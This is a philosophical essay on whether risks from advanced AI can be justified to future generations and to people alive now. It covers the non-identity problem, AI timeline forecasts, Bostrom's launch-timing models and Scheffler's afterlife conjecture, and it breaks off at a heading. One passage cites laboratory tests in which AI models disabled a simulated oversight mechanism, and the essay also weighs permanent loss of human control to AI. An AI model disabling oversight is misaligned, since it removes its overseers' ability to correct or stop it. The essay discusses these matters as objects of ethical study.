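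The choice of permission matters even more for AI, because developers choose how fast to go as well as whether to go ahead. Suppose a delay of twenty years would cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Someone born in 2200 would get the benefits of AI either way, so the delay would raise her expected gain from 4 years to 4.5. People alive now could lose a lot, since some would die before the new medicines arrived. The risk passes the test as part of a permission to develop AI at all, but fails as part of a permission to develop it twenty years sooner, because the extra speed brings posterity extra danger and almost no extra benefit. Speed might lower posterity's total risk if early AI would prevent other disasters, or if a delay would let someone more careless take the lead, but a developer who argues this would have to show that it is true.

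Hansson would also object to relying on expected gains. He explains that averages are a good guide to road safety because there are so many accidents. If seat belts reduce the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will survive each year. This reasoning doesn't apply to a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, because there is no long run over which good and bad luck even out. The same is true of an AI catastrophe, which would hit nearly everyone in a generation or nobody. If it happened, there would be no unharmed majority to help the victims.

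Nobody knows *p* either. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may make up most of the risk. Suppose the experts put *p* at 1%, but there is a one in five chance that they have misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 20%. The probability to use is then 4.8%, and a risk that seemed to pass the test comfortably no longer gives the later person an equal share.

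### Better off than whom?

The formula weighs a future woman's gains and losses as though she would be born in 2200 with or without AI, but the non-identity problem rules this out. We could count her existence as a benefit, but then every policy that leaves people with lives worth living would pass the test, including the one that ends with the earthquake.

Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, notes that the non-identity problem affects good policies as well as bad ones. If AI can't make a woman in 2200 worse off because she would not have existed without it, it can't make her better off either, even if it cures every disease she would have caught. Both *B* and *L* disappear, so she gains nothing from the system that endangered her. A developer who appeals to future cures therefore has to allow for future losses too, and can't use the problem to deny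 that AI can harm the people of 2200.

We could instead measure benefit and harm from a fixed threshold of welfare. Gosseries, a philosopher of intergenerational justice, objects that this misses injustice among people who are all above the threshold. If one policy would leave everyone very well off and another only moderately so, neither harms anybody, but we may still think justice requires the first. Unruh replies that the threshold can measure benefits as well as harms, so a distribution may be unjust because some people benefit much more than others. This suits the fair-share version, which has to compare shares. But the threshold can't show whether people fare better with AI than without it. Suppose we set it at 50 years of healthy life, and people in 2200 get 55 after a collapse, while people living then would have had 75 without AI. Those who get 55 count as having benefited by five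 years.

Gosseries prefers to separate justice from harm, so that a policy can give later people an unjust share without harming anyone. Unruh doubts that this solves the problem. She imagines two policies with very short-term benefits. The first is safe for a hundred years and then endangers people whose existence depends on the choice. The second endangers people within the century who will exist whatever we choose. Both are unjust, but on the usual account of harm only the second also harms anyone. If harm matters in addition to justice, we have more reason to avoid the second policy, and the distant victims get less protection than the nearer ones. We would then have more reason to prevent an AI catastrophe in 2060 than an equally bad one in 2200.

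The test works better if it compares positions instead of individuals. *B* and *L* then measure the difference between whoever lives in 2200 with AI and whoever lives then without it. This comparison needs a defence, because nobody will occupy both positions.

### Can a risk wrong people it never harms?

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, asks us to imagine a parent teaching a young child to ride a bicycle when a driver speeds past. Nobody is hurt, but the driver has still wronged them both. Kumar thinks we would wrong later people in the same way by adopting Parfit's risky energy policy, even if the earthquake never came.

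Kumar's argument uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Such a principle covers everybody in a certain type of situation, so we have to assess it without knowing whom it will affect. Kumar therefore compares standpoints, his term for the reasons that people in a given position typically have. A driver has reasons to go fast, and a bystander has reasons to want safety that count for more when an injury is more likely. Since we make this comparison before anyone knows whether an injury will occur, a driver can wrong a bystander without hitting him.

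Kumar then argues that we always assess a risk to someone under a general description. For example, a man's chance of going bald before fifty is the proportion of men like him who do. Kumar describes a couple whose doctors tell them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice, and the child happens to be healthy and to carry no harmful mutation. The couple still put their child at risk, given what they could know at the time. In the same way, the community puts people in the further future at risk, even though nobody can say who they will be.

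Kumar thinks it matters that the community wrongs these people and does not merely make the world worse, because we usually give duties owed to particular people priority over other moral reasons. If our duty to protect the climate for later people were not owed to anyone, protecting jobs today could take priority over it just because the workers are alive.

Parfit imagined someone with a short but worthwhile life who would not regret that his mother had him, and who would waive any right that she violated by having him. People born under the risky policy might do the same. Kumar replies that a choice isn't permissible just because nobody regrets it. Later people should judge us by what we could expect for whoever lived after us. They could blame us by that standard and still be glad to exist.

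Kumar's choice of description is harder to justify. The couple could not have known which genes their child would have, but the community can know that anyone the waste kills will owe their existence to the policy. It could just as well describe them as "people who will live only if we do this". Kumar rules out that description by assuming that an interest in existing is not part of any standpoint. The assumption is plausible, since nobody is worse off for never having been conceived, but much of the argument depends on it.

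If Kumar is right, the non-identity problem does not undermine premise 3, at least for catastrophes that later people would live through. But his account does not support premise 1, because it holds that a risk wrongs people when the reasons for it are too weak, whether or not those people could impose a similar risk in return.

### What can developers foresee?

Another doubt about premise 3 is whether anyone can be responsible for effects so far in the future. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for consequences they could have foreseen. They can be responsible without knowing the odds. A driver who speeds past a school is reckless even if he doesn't know the chance of hitting a child. He is excused only if he didn't know what could go wrong and couldn't have found out.

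Ekeli thinks we are largely ignorant about the distant future. Nobody a hundred years ago could have foreseen how people live today, and we don't know which resources or technologies our successors will depend on. But we can be fairly sure they will need food, water, air and shelter. He therefore proposes a norm that applies when a risk threatens the ability of future generations to meet these physiological needs and scientifically based scenarios support the claim that it does. Under this norm, we should abandon the activity that creates the risk, regulate it to make the harm less likely, or set aside resources to help later people cope.

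A collapse of farming and medicine would clearly meet the first condition. Whether AI risk meets the second is more contested. Ekeli asks for scenarios that scientists can examine and criticise, but doesn't require agreement or precise probabilities. The laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, are evidence of this kind. But they fall far short of showing that AI could cause a famine in 2200, and Bareis and colleagues found many of the published claims about existential risk unsubstantiated.

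Ekeli considers three ways to decide what to do when experts disagree, and finds problems with all of them. We could wait for better evidence, but it may come too late to prevent irreversible damage. We could follow the Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal and prepare for a risk higher than any of the competing theories predicts, but then we would base policy on the most pessimistic scenario, however much that burdens people now. Or we could let experts and the affected parties decide together, but future people can't take part, and it is unclear who should speak for them. Their interests may also conflict. AI might make people richer in 2100 and lead to a collapse in 2200, and one representative could hardly argue for both groups.

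Ekeli's norm is much less strict than the comparable-risk version. It permits a risky activity with adequate safeguards, and other moral considerations can override the norm. He suggests that these may include the physiological needs of people alive now, because only we can meet those needs, while several generations can help meet the needs of later people. On that basis, an AI system that ended malaria might justify a risk that a better office assistant would not. He also rejects relying on later technology to solve the problems we leave, because we don't know that it will and somebody would have to pay to develop it.

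The norm's main weakness is that it covers only physiological needs, so it gives no reason to object to a permanent loss of control that leaves people comfortable.

### Three catastrophes, three verdicts

**Extinction.** If AI killed everyone in 2040, posterity would never exist, and people who never exist cannot lose their lives. Anyone alive in 2200 would exist only if the extinction had not happened. The risk of such an extinction therefore endangers no one in posterity. Premise 3 is false for this kind of catastrophe, so posterity has no complaint under either version of the test.

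This has a strange consequence when we compare two AI projects, each with a 12% chance of disaster. The first might cause a collapse in 2200, and the second might kill everyone within twenty years. On the figures above, a later person's expected gain from the first project is −1 year, so it fails. The second passes as far as posterity is concerned, because every later person who is ever born gets the full five years. The test for posterity therefore favors the second project, though it is surely not the better one.

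The test gives this result because it covers only people who face a risk. The people killed in 2040 would have a complaint. Whether the absence of everyone after them makes things worse is a separate question, and Torres (2025) sets out three positions on it in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. On further-loss views, the loss of what would have followed is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. A fair exchange of risks can't settle which is right, because people who never exist can't take part in an exchange.

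Extinction in 2200 is different because it would kill members of posterity. That risk fails the comparable-risk version of the test, and it passes the fair-share version only if its probability is low enough and the benefits before 2200 are large enough.

**Permanent loss of control.** Later people would exist in this case, so any chance of it fails the comparable-risk version. Whether it passes the fair-share version depends on what counts as a loss. If AI kept everyone comfortable and still gave them the five extra years, they would lose no welfare and the risk would pass at any probability, but someone who values self-government will reject that conclusion. Suppose people would give up 25 years of healthy life to keep control of their own affairs. Losing control would then leave them 20 years worse off, even with the five extra years, and their expected gain is 5 − 25*p*. They gain overall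 if the probability is below 20%, and they get an equal share if it is at most 4%. But if no amount of comfort could make up for losing control, even a one in a billion chance would fail.

One argument for counting the loss comes from the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who holds that imposing a risk on someone takes away options that used to be safe and so reduces her autonomy. Meyer and colleagues reply that this can't be true of every risk, since a tiny danger that a person never notices hardly makes her less free. Oberdiek's argument is more convincing when a choice ties later people to a single path, as in their example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Later generations would have to keep spraying for a long time, because the carbon dioxide would still be there and stopping could cause sudden and very damaging warming. Losing control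 to AI would be worse, since later people could not choose to stop even if they accepted the damage. Meyer and colleagues suggest that irreversible, pervasive risks probably need different treatment from isolated ones that people can recover from, so developers should have to meet a stricter limit here than the 4% in the example.

**Survivable collapse.** The comparable-risk version again forbids any chance of collapse, but the fair-share version works best here, because later people would exist and their losses would be of a familiar kind. They would be hungrier, sicker and shorter-lived than other people would have been in their place. The risk can pass if it is small and the benefits of AI last long enough to reach them. It is much harder to justify if most of the benefits are used up within a few decades and the collapse comes later, as with Parfit's buried waste. If developers could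 make a collapse less likely by going more slowly, people born in 2200 would gain almost nothing in return for the extra danger of going faster.

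## What changes if the catastrophe would mostly strike people already alive?

Future generations are hard to include in a fair exchange of risk because they live so long after the people who take the risk. If AI killed everyone within the next few years, nearly all the victims would be people alive today, who exist regardless of what developers decide and can at least object. How much this matters depends partly on when AI that powerful might arrive.

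### When might such AI arrive?

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, which studies the pace of AI progress, focuses on the *automated coder*, AI so good at programming that its developer would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Coding agents had improved faster over the winter than the group expected.

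In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Separate extrapolations from the length of the programming tasks AI can finish, how much it speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they will be too early if governments or companies slow it down.

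The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel considered AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date applies only if the AI arrives this century, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

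Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls in between. Its median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 in late July 2026, and February 2033 in early September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. To count, a single system must pass several tests, including assembling a model car, which also requires some physical skill.

The definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Kokotajlo also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard of ability than the panel's. His median is November 2028, according to another comment on the AI Futures Project's update.

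None of these dates is for a catastrophe, because AI that can do every desk job might never kill anyone, or might do so only after decades of use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts imagined that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity doubled from 5% by 2050 to 10% by 2100.

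### How many of the victims are alive today?

Suppose that everyone dies *T* years from now. The share of the victims born after today is

*bTs* / *N*,

where *b* is the number of births a year, *s* is the fraction of those babies who are still alive when the catastrophe comes, and *N* is the world population at that time.

Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, which uses United Nations projections, puts births at 130 to 140 million a year over the coming decades. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the population at 8.3 billion now, 9 billion by 2037 and 10 billion by 2058. The figures below use 135 million births a year and assume that 3% of the babies born in the next five years, and 5% of those born in the next thirty, die before the catastrophe. These percentages are guesses, but they can't be far wrong, because most people who die are old. The United Nations expects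 more than half of all deaths to be at age 80 or over by the late 2050s.

| Everyone dies in | Victims born after today | All victims | Share born after today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2031) | 0.65 billion | 8.6 billion | About 8% |
| 30 years (2056) | 3.8 billion | 9.9 billion | About 39% |
| 110 years (2136) | Almost everyone | Almost everyone | Almost 100% |

If the catastrophe came in mid-2028, about 3% of the victims would be people born after today. If it came in 2050, the panel's median date for capable AI, the share would be about a third. They would be the majority only if it came later than about 2066.

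In the strict sense, posterity means people whose lives never overlap with those of anyone alive in 2026. Few or none of the victims would fit that description even in 2136, because a few of today's babies might still be alive at 110. Many victims, though, would have overlapped only with people who were children in 2026 and had no part in the decision.

Extinction in 2031 would kill 8.6 billion people. It would also prevent some 3.4 billion births by 2056 and all later ones, but people who never exist can't lose their lives, so only the 8.6 billion would have been in danger.

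### Does it help that developers would die too?

The head of an AI company would die in an extinction along with everybody else, but sharing a risk with people doesn't make it a fair exchange of risks. A captain who sails into a storm risks his own life as well as his passengers', but the passengers do nothing to endanger him. Similarly, a rice farmer in Bangladesh poses no comparable danger to an AI developer in California, so the risk fails the comparable-risk version of the test even though both of them could die.

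Rival developers endanger one another about equally, which satisfies the comparable-risk version among themselves. But they could all end up worse off, as Ann and Ben do when each drives for a benefit smaller than the danger.

The fair-share version depends on what each person gains. Suppose the developer and the farmer both have 40 years left to live, and AI has a 10% chance of killing them both. If it goes well, the developer gains the equivalent of 20 years of healthy life from new medicine and enormous wealth, while the farmer gains 5. The developer's expected net gain is then 14 years and the farmer's is half a year. They face the same risk, but the developer gets nearly all of the net benefit, which Hansson's rule on fair shares forbids.

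Even when the developer shares the danger, he can accept more risk than the farmer would want. The developer comes out ahead at any risk below 33%, but the farmer only below 11%. A developer who thinks only of himself will accept a 20% risk, which puts him 8 years ahead and the farmer 4 years behind. If they split the benefits equally, each gains 12.5 years when things go well, and both come out ahead at any risk below about 24%. Sharing the benefits would therefore help the farmer more than sharing the danger does.

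A developer's wish to survive still gives him some reason to be careful, but perhaps less than one would hope. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Humanity can wait a century for safer AI, but a sixty-year-old developer would not live long enough to benefit from it.

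An equal split of the profits would also leave the farmer without a say. The developer may think the risk is 2% when the farmer thinks it is 20%, and only the developer's estimate counts. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this complaint on his own behalf in *Full speed ahead*, writing that Dario Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström, now 58, lives to 65. One proposed remedy is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. It aims to allow time for safety research, spread the benefits of AI and prevent a small group from gaining unprecedented power.

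### Do the interests of people alive now favour caution?

A 1% chance of killing 8.6 billion people in 2031 amounts to 86 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes at the 2024 death rate of 7.64 per thousand. Even a small risk of extinction would therefore be among the worst dangers that people now face, and removing it would be worth a great deal to them even if no one cared about later generations. This argument for caution avoids the non-identity problem and should convince people who doubt that they owe anything to posterity.

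But people alive now also have a lot to gain from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the danger of superintelligence widely known, works out what follows if we consider only their interests. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

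His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

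so *x* can be as high as 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left, the limit drops to 33%. It also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year in some of his later models. With that discount applied here, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 only about 33, so the limit drops to 44%.

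Developers can also wait, and Bostrom's other models estimate how long they should. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile for an average adult with a 2.5% chance of dying in any year until the risk has dropped to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, but the adult would also have about a 2% chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Reaching that level takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%.

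However, Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the work. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He also says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he added in an online discussion of the paper that he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people all things considered.

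The surgery analogy leaves out consent, which matters a great deal for fair exchange. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few AI companies would expose eight billion people to the risk without having asked most of them. Bostrom's model can show that accepting the risk would be prudent for someone, but not that others may accept it on her behalf.

The model also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone. Bostrom sets aside who gets the profits, but a farmer who can't afford the treatment faces the full risk and gets none of the extra centuries. Averages can hide this unfairness. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected fraction of people killed, so the model's result is the same for a 20% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that a fifth of humanity dies. If that fifth were the world's poorest people, the second case would be much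 like Hansson's society in which one class does all the dangerous jobs.

### Children and the very old

People of different ages would want a developer to launch at very different times. The table below uses Bostrom's formula to calculate the best launch time for each of three people, again assuming that success brings 1,400 years of life and that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Person | Years left without AI | Launch is best once the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
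|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 85 | 6 | 61% | None | None |
| Average adult | 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| Aged about 8 | 70 | 11% | 5 years | 14 years |

The formula treats each person's yearly chance of death as constant, so the wait it gives for the child is too short. A child is very unlikely to die in the next ten years, so she loses little by waiting.

If AI adds only 20 years to each life, some risks are good for the old and bad for the young. The 85-year-old would have 26 years instead of 6, so a launch increases her life expectancy at any risk up to 77%. The child would have 90 years instead of 70, so her limit is 22%. At a risk of 20%, the 85-year-old gains almost 15 years on average and the child gains 2, so the child doesn't get a fair share if that means an equal gain. The surgery analogy suits the 85-year-old, who will probably die soon without a breakthrough, but not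 a healthy eight-year-old, who has no condition that needs an operation this decade.

Fairness may not require an equal gain, though. Many people think the worse off should have priority, and Bostrom argues that this generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Whether it does so here depends on whether the old woman, who has fewer years left but has already had 85, is worse off than the child.

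Bostrom doubts that years already lived should count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just because he has lived less, so Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare how long each person's whole life will be. In his example, both patients would die at the same age without the therapy, but an AI catastrophe would kill the child at 8 and the old woman at 85, leaving the child with by far the shorter life. Someone who gives priority to the people with the shortest whole lives therefore has a reason to protect children from the gamble, as well as a reason to develop AI quickly to help the sick.

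Bostrom also considers the idea that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. If so, the old gain less from a successful launch and the young have more to lose, so the best date is considerably later. He replies that people find extra years at eighty unappealing because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they may put children at risk to live longer.

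A grandmother may prefer to delay the launch for her granddaughter's sake, even if she won't live to see it. Bostrom answers that the young also love their parents and grandparents and may want an earlier launch for their sake, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

### What short timelines leave untouched

Even if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, future generations would still have a complaint about any catastrophe that people survive. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone. In his model, this is a reason to accept a higher chance of misalignment, because more of the people alive now would survive it. For future generations, it could be a reason to accept only a lower chance. If people permanently lost control to AI in 2030 but lived on, everyone born in 2200 would live without control too, and would have had no more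 say in it than if it had happened in 2190.

In a slow catastrophe, people also suffer long after AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees about a one in four chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, and some of the panel expected AI to strengthen surveillance and repression. This could make later mistakes harder to correct, though it isn't an AI catastrophe in itself. If systems deployed in 2030 lead to a collapse in 2100, most of the victims will have been born after today.

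Early extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, a loss that Bostrom's analysis of existing people leaves out. He notes that some people alive now care about future generations, so their interests may include more than their own survival. His earlier work found that a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity more likely to survive. Suppose humanity's survival is the only aim, other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, and research still cuts AI risk by 10% a year. It would then be best to wait until AI risk fell to about 1%. For the average adult in the table, it would be best to launch when the risk was 19%, about 28 years earlier.

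## Do later generations repay earlier ones by continuing their projects?

Bostrom's models count the years of life that people alive now might gain or lose, but many people also care about what happens after they die. Later generations may be able to give us something back by looking after what we care about. The usual view is that they can't give us anything. O'Neill's *Future Generations* (1993) opens with Robert Goodin's claim that no theory of justice between generations could rest on reciprocity. Goodin borrowed Joseph Addison's joke about an old college fellow who was tired of always doing things for posterity and wanted to "see Posterity do something for us".

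O'Neill thinks later people already do something for us, because they can make our work succeed or fail. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks much of what we do would lose its point if nobody came after us. If O'Neill and Scheffler are right, later people may be able to impose a risk on us after all, and some kind of exchange may be possible.

### The asteroid and the childless world

In *The Afterlife*, the main lectures in *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after us. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent to the asteroid just because it comes too late to hurt them. A cancer researcher, for example, would probably lose motivation. She works now even though she knows she may die before anyone finds a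 cure, but if everyone else will die within a month of her death, a cure would help almost nobody.

The asteroid also kills our children and friends, so perhaps we would be upset only for them. Scheffler avoids this complication with P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will die out. James imagines widespread apathy and despair, in which even sex, music and food lose much of their appeal. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this assumption the *afterlife conjecture*.

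Scheffler then compares the childless world with ours. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and we don't treat this as a crisis. People in the childless world live just as long, and the only difference is that nobody replaces them, yet this would be a catastrophe. Scheffler infers that in one respect the existence of strangers who are not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. So we depend on later people, although we usually think of them as depending on us.

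One objection is that the last generation's despair might be selfish, because they would have nobody to nurse them in old age. Scheffler replies that people would still find the end of humanity catastrophic even if robots could look after them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that things we value for their own sake would lose their value. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that both scenarios might leave value and meaning largely intact. Scheffler makes exceptions for friendship, relief from severe pain, and games such as Monopoly. His conjecture is most convincing for work meant to help later people, and much less convincing for playing the piano.

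The dependence also seems to have a time limit. Humanity will die out eventually, but this bothers almost nobody. Scheffler thinks people need only be confident that humanity will last for a healthy and indefinitely long period after their own deaths. A cancer researcher may therefore depend a good deal on the people of 2200 but very little on anyone alive in a million years.

Later people can repay us only if we depend on them and not just on our belief that they will exist. Suppose a drug could convince a researcher that humanity will survive when it won't. If all she needs is confidence, the drug is enough, and later people contribute nothing. Scheffler expects that most of us would think the drug a poor substitute, because we want our work to be worth doing and not just to seem so. He takes this as evidence that we believe the value of our activities depends on humanity's actual survival.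 He admits that this belief could be wrong, though he finds that implausible for cancer research and is less certain about scholarship.

Scheffler's second book on the subject, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason to care about later people. We have an interest in their existence because our projects need them. Many of us love humanity and would grieve at its end. Much else that we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, would end with it. And we have reasons of reciprocity, because we and they depend on each other. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, distinguish two ways we depend on later people. Our activities need successors to be valuable, and the prospect of having no successors would distress us. But Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how this dependence produces a reason of reciprocity,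 especially one that Scheffler says is not moral.

According to the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who also reviewed the book, Scheffler sees the relationship as relevantly similar to that between two people who regularly scratch each other's backs. But each of those people does something for the other, whereas a woman born in 2200 helps give today's cancer research its point just by being someone who could get cancer. She may never have heard of the researchers.

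### Work that outlasts its maker

O'Neill gives later people a larger role. He argues that the success of one generation's work depends on what later generations make of it, and he draws his examples mainly from science. Successors can complete a line of research, neglect it, or discredit it. One example comes from the history of vector analysis, which O'Neill cites. The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, a kind of four-part number, in 1843 and spent much of his remaining twenty-two years on them. After his death most physicists turned to simpler methods, and his later career came to look like a waste of talent. In the late twentieth century, programmers began using quaternions to rotate objects in computer graphics. If O'Neill is right, those programmers made Hamilton's life go better more than a century after his death.

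The philosopher Janna Thompson calls concerns like Hamilton's *lifetime-transcending interests*, meaning interests in what happens outside a person's lifetime. Someone may want her children to prosper after she dies, her reputation to stay intact, or her country to keep a promise it made before she was born. God and the Good Life, in *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, explains that Thompson sees individuals as part of a community that includes its past and future members, and that these interests create obligations among them. If someone expects her successors to honour her will, she should honour similar wishes from people who died before her.

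This arrangement lets each generation serve its predecessors' interests and ask its successors to do the same for it. This differs from passing benefits forward, where the recipients are always later generations. But the obligations Thompson describes hold between members of a continuing political community. An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, including many whose ancestors shared no community with the developers and whose descendants will have no reason to continue the developers' projects.

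### Can anyone benefit or harm the dead?

O'Neill's argument works only if events after a person's death can be good or bad for her. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, suspects that most people would deny this, but notes that two of the three main theories of well-being are compatible with it. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, then a man who wants cremation is worse off if his family buries him. If it consists in having certain goods, such as knowledge or achievement, events after his death may affect how many of them he had. The third theory, hedonism, counts only pleasure and pain, so it rules out posthumous harm because the dead feel neither.

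The main defence of posthumous harm starts with harms that living people never notice. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. He never finds out or suffers for it, but many people think his life is going badly. If they are right, something can be bad for a person without affecting his experience. Now suppose the mockery begins the day after his funeral. He doesn't know about it in either case, so defenders of posthumous harm see no reason to count it as a harm only when he is alive.

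Opponents reply that the two cases differ because harm needs someone to suffer it. The betrayed man exists while his friends mock him, but the dead man does not. This is the *problem of the missing subject*, which goes back to Epicurus.

Defenders of posthumous harm most often answer that the harm occurs while the person is alive. Suppose an engineer spends ten years on a bridge that collapses a week after she dies. It was already true during those years that the bridge would fail, so her career was going worse than she thought, and the collapse doesn't have to change the past. Other defenders place the harm after death, by finding a surrogate for the dead person or by denying that harm needs an existing subject. Still others hold that an event can be bad for someone without being bad for her at any particular time.

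The first answer is plausible for people who care about achieving things as well as feeling that they have. Anyone who thinks the betrayed man has lost nothing will reject it, and philosophers have not settled which theory of well-being is right. The repayment argument therefore rests on a premise that a reasonable person can deny.

We can also have duties concerning the dead even if we can't harm them. Heathwood notes that burying the man who wanted cremation might break a promise or violate his rights even if it doesn't harm him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly bases some duties to past people partly on the rights they had while alive. But these duties don't show that we can repay the dead. If the man gains nothing from his cremation, his family may have done what they ought to do, but they haven't given him anything.

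The problem that no one exists to suffer the harm applies only to the dead. People in a famine in 2200 would exist when they were hungry, even though they don't exist now.

### Is this an exchange of risks?

If later people can benefit and harm the dead, then we risk our successors abandoning what we value, and they risk being destroyed by us. Scheffler describes valuing as risky, because anyone who values something is exposed to what happens to it. In theory, the two risks could be the same size. Suppose a researcher thinks that losing her life's work would be as bad as losing two years of healthy life, and there is a 45% chance that her successors will drop it. Her expected loss is 0.9 years. A person born in 2200 who faces a 2% chance of losing 45 years has the same expected loss.

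But the worst later people can do to the researcher is make her past life less successful than she hoped, whereas we could kill them young. Many people would accept a substantial chance of being forgotten to avoid a small chance of starving, even if the expected harms were equal. This difference in kind is enough to fail the comparable-risk version of the test.

Later people who drop a project usually withhold a benefit rather than impose a risk. The researcher's work would also remain unfinished if nobody came after her, so successors who ignore it leave her no worse off than if she had none. They would do more than withhold a benefit if they faked evidence against her or ruined her reputation. AI developers who cause a collapse also do more than that, since people in 2200 would have been better fed if others had run the world more carefully.

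Earlier and later generations also differ in how much choice they have over the risks they bear. A researcher who starts a two-century project knows that other people will have to finish it, and she could have chosen a shorter one. We have less choice about our deepest attachments, since parents can't just decide not to care what happens to their children. But even a parent has some say in how much of his happiness to stake on the distant future, whereas someone born in 2200 has no say in whether people in 2026 gamble with her food supply.

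The repayment may not even be voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that living people can make it costly for their successors to drop a project. If we build a city that people can cross only by car, its residents may still be repairing our motorways in 2150 because they can't afford to replace them. They would be continuing our project, but it would be odd to count that as returning a favour.

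Control is even more one-sided. Scheffler regards our control over humanity's survival as good fortune, because it lets us protect something we depend on. But later people can't offer to continue a developer's projects on condition that he slows down, because he will have taken all his risks before they decide whether to continue them. Imagining how they will judge him may make him behave better, but that depends on his conscience.

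On the fair-share version, counting this repayment lowers the risk the developer can justify, because later generations would be benefiting the people who endanger them. In the earlier example, a person alive now expected to gain four years from AI, and a later person got an equal share if the probability of catastrophe was at most 2%. Suppose the continuation of our projects is worth another half a year to a person alive now, as long as no catastrophe occurs. The limit then falls to about 1%, because the later person needs a larger gain to match ours. If we leave the projects out because people would have continued them with or without AI, the limit stays at 2%.

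### A confirmed theory and a converted church

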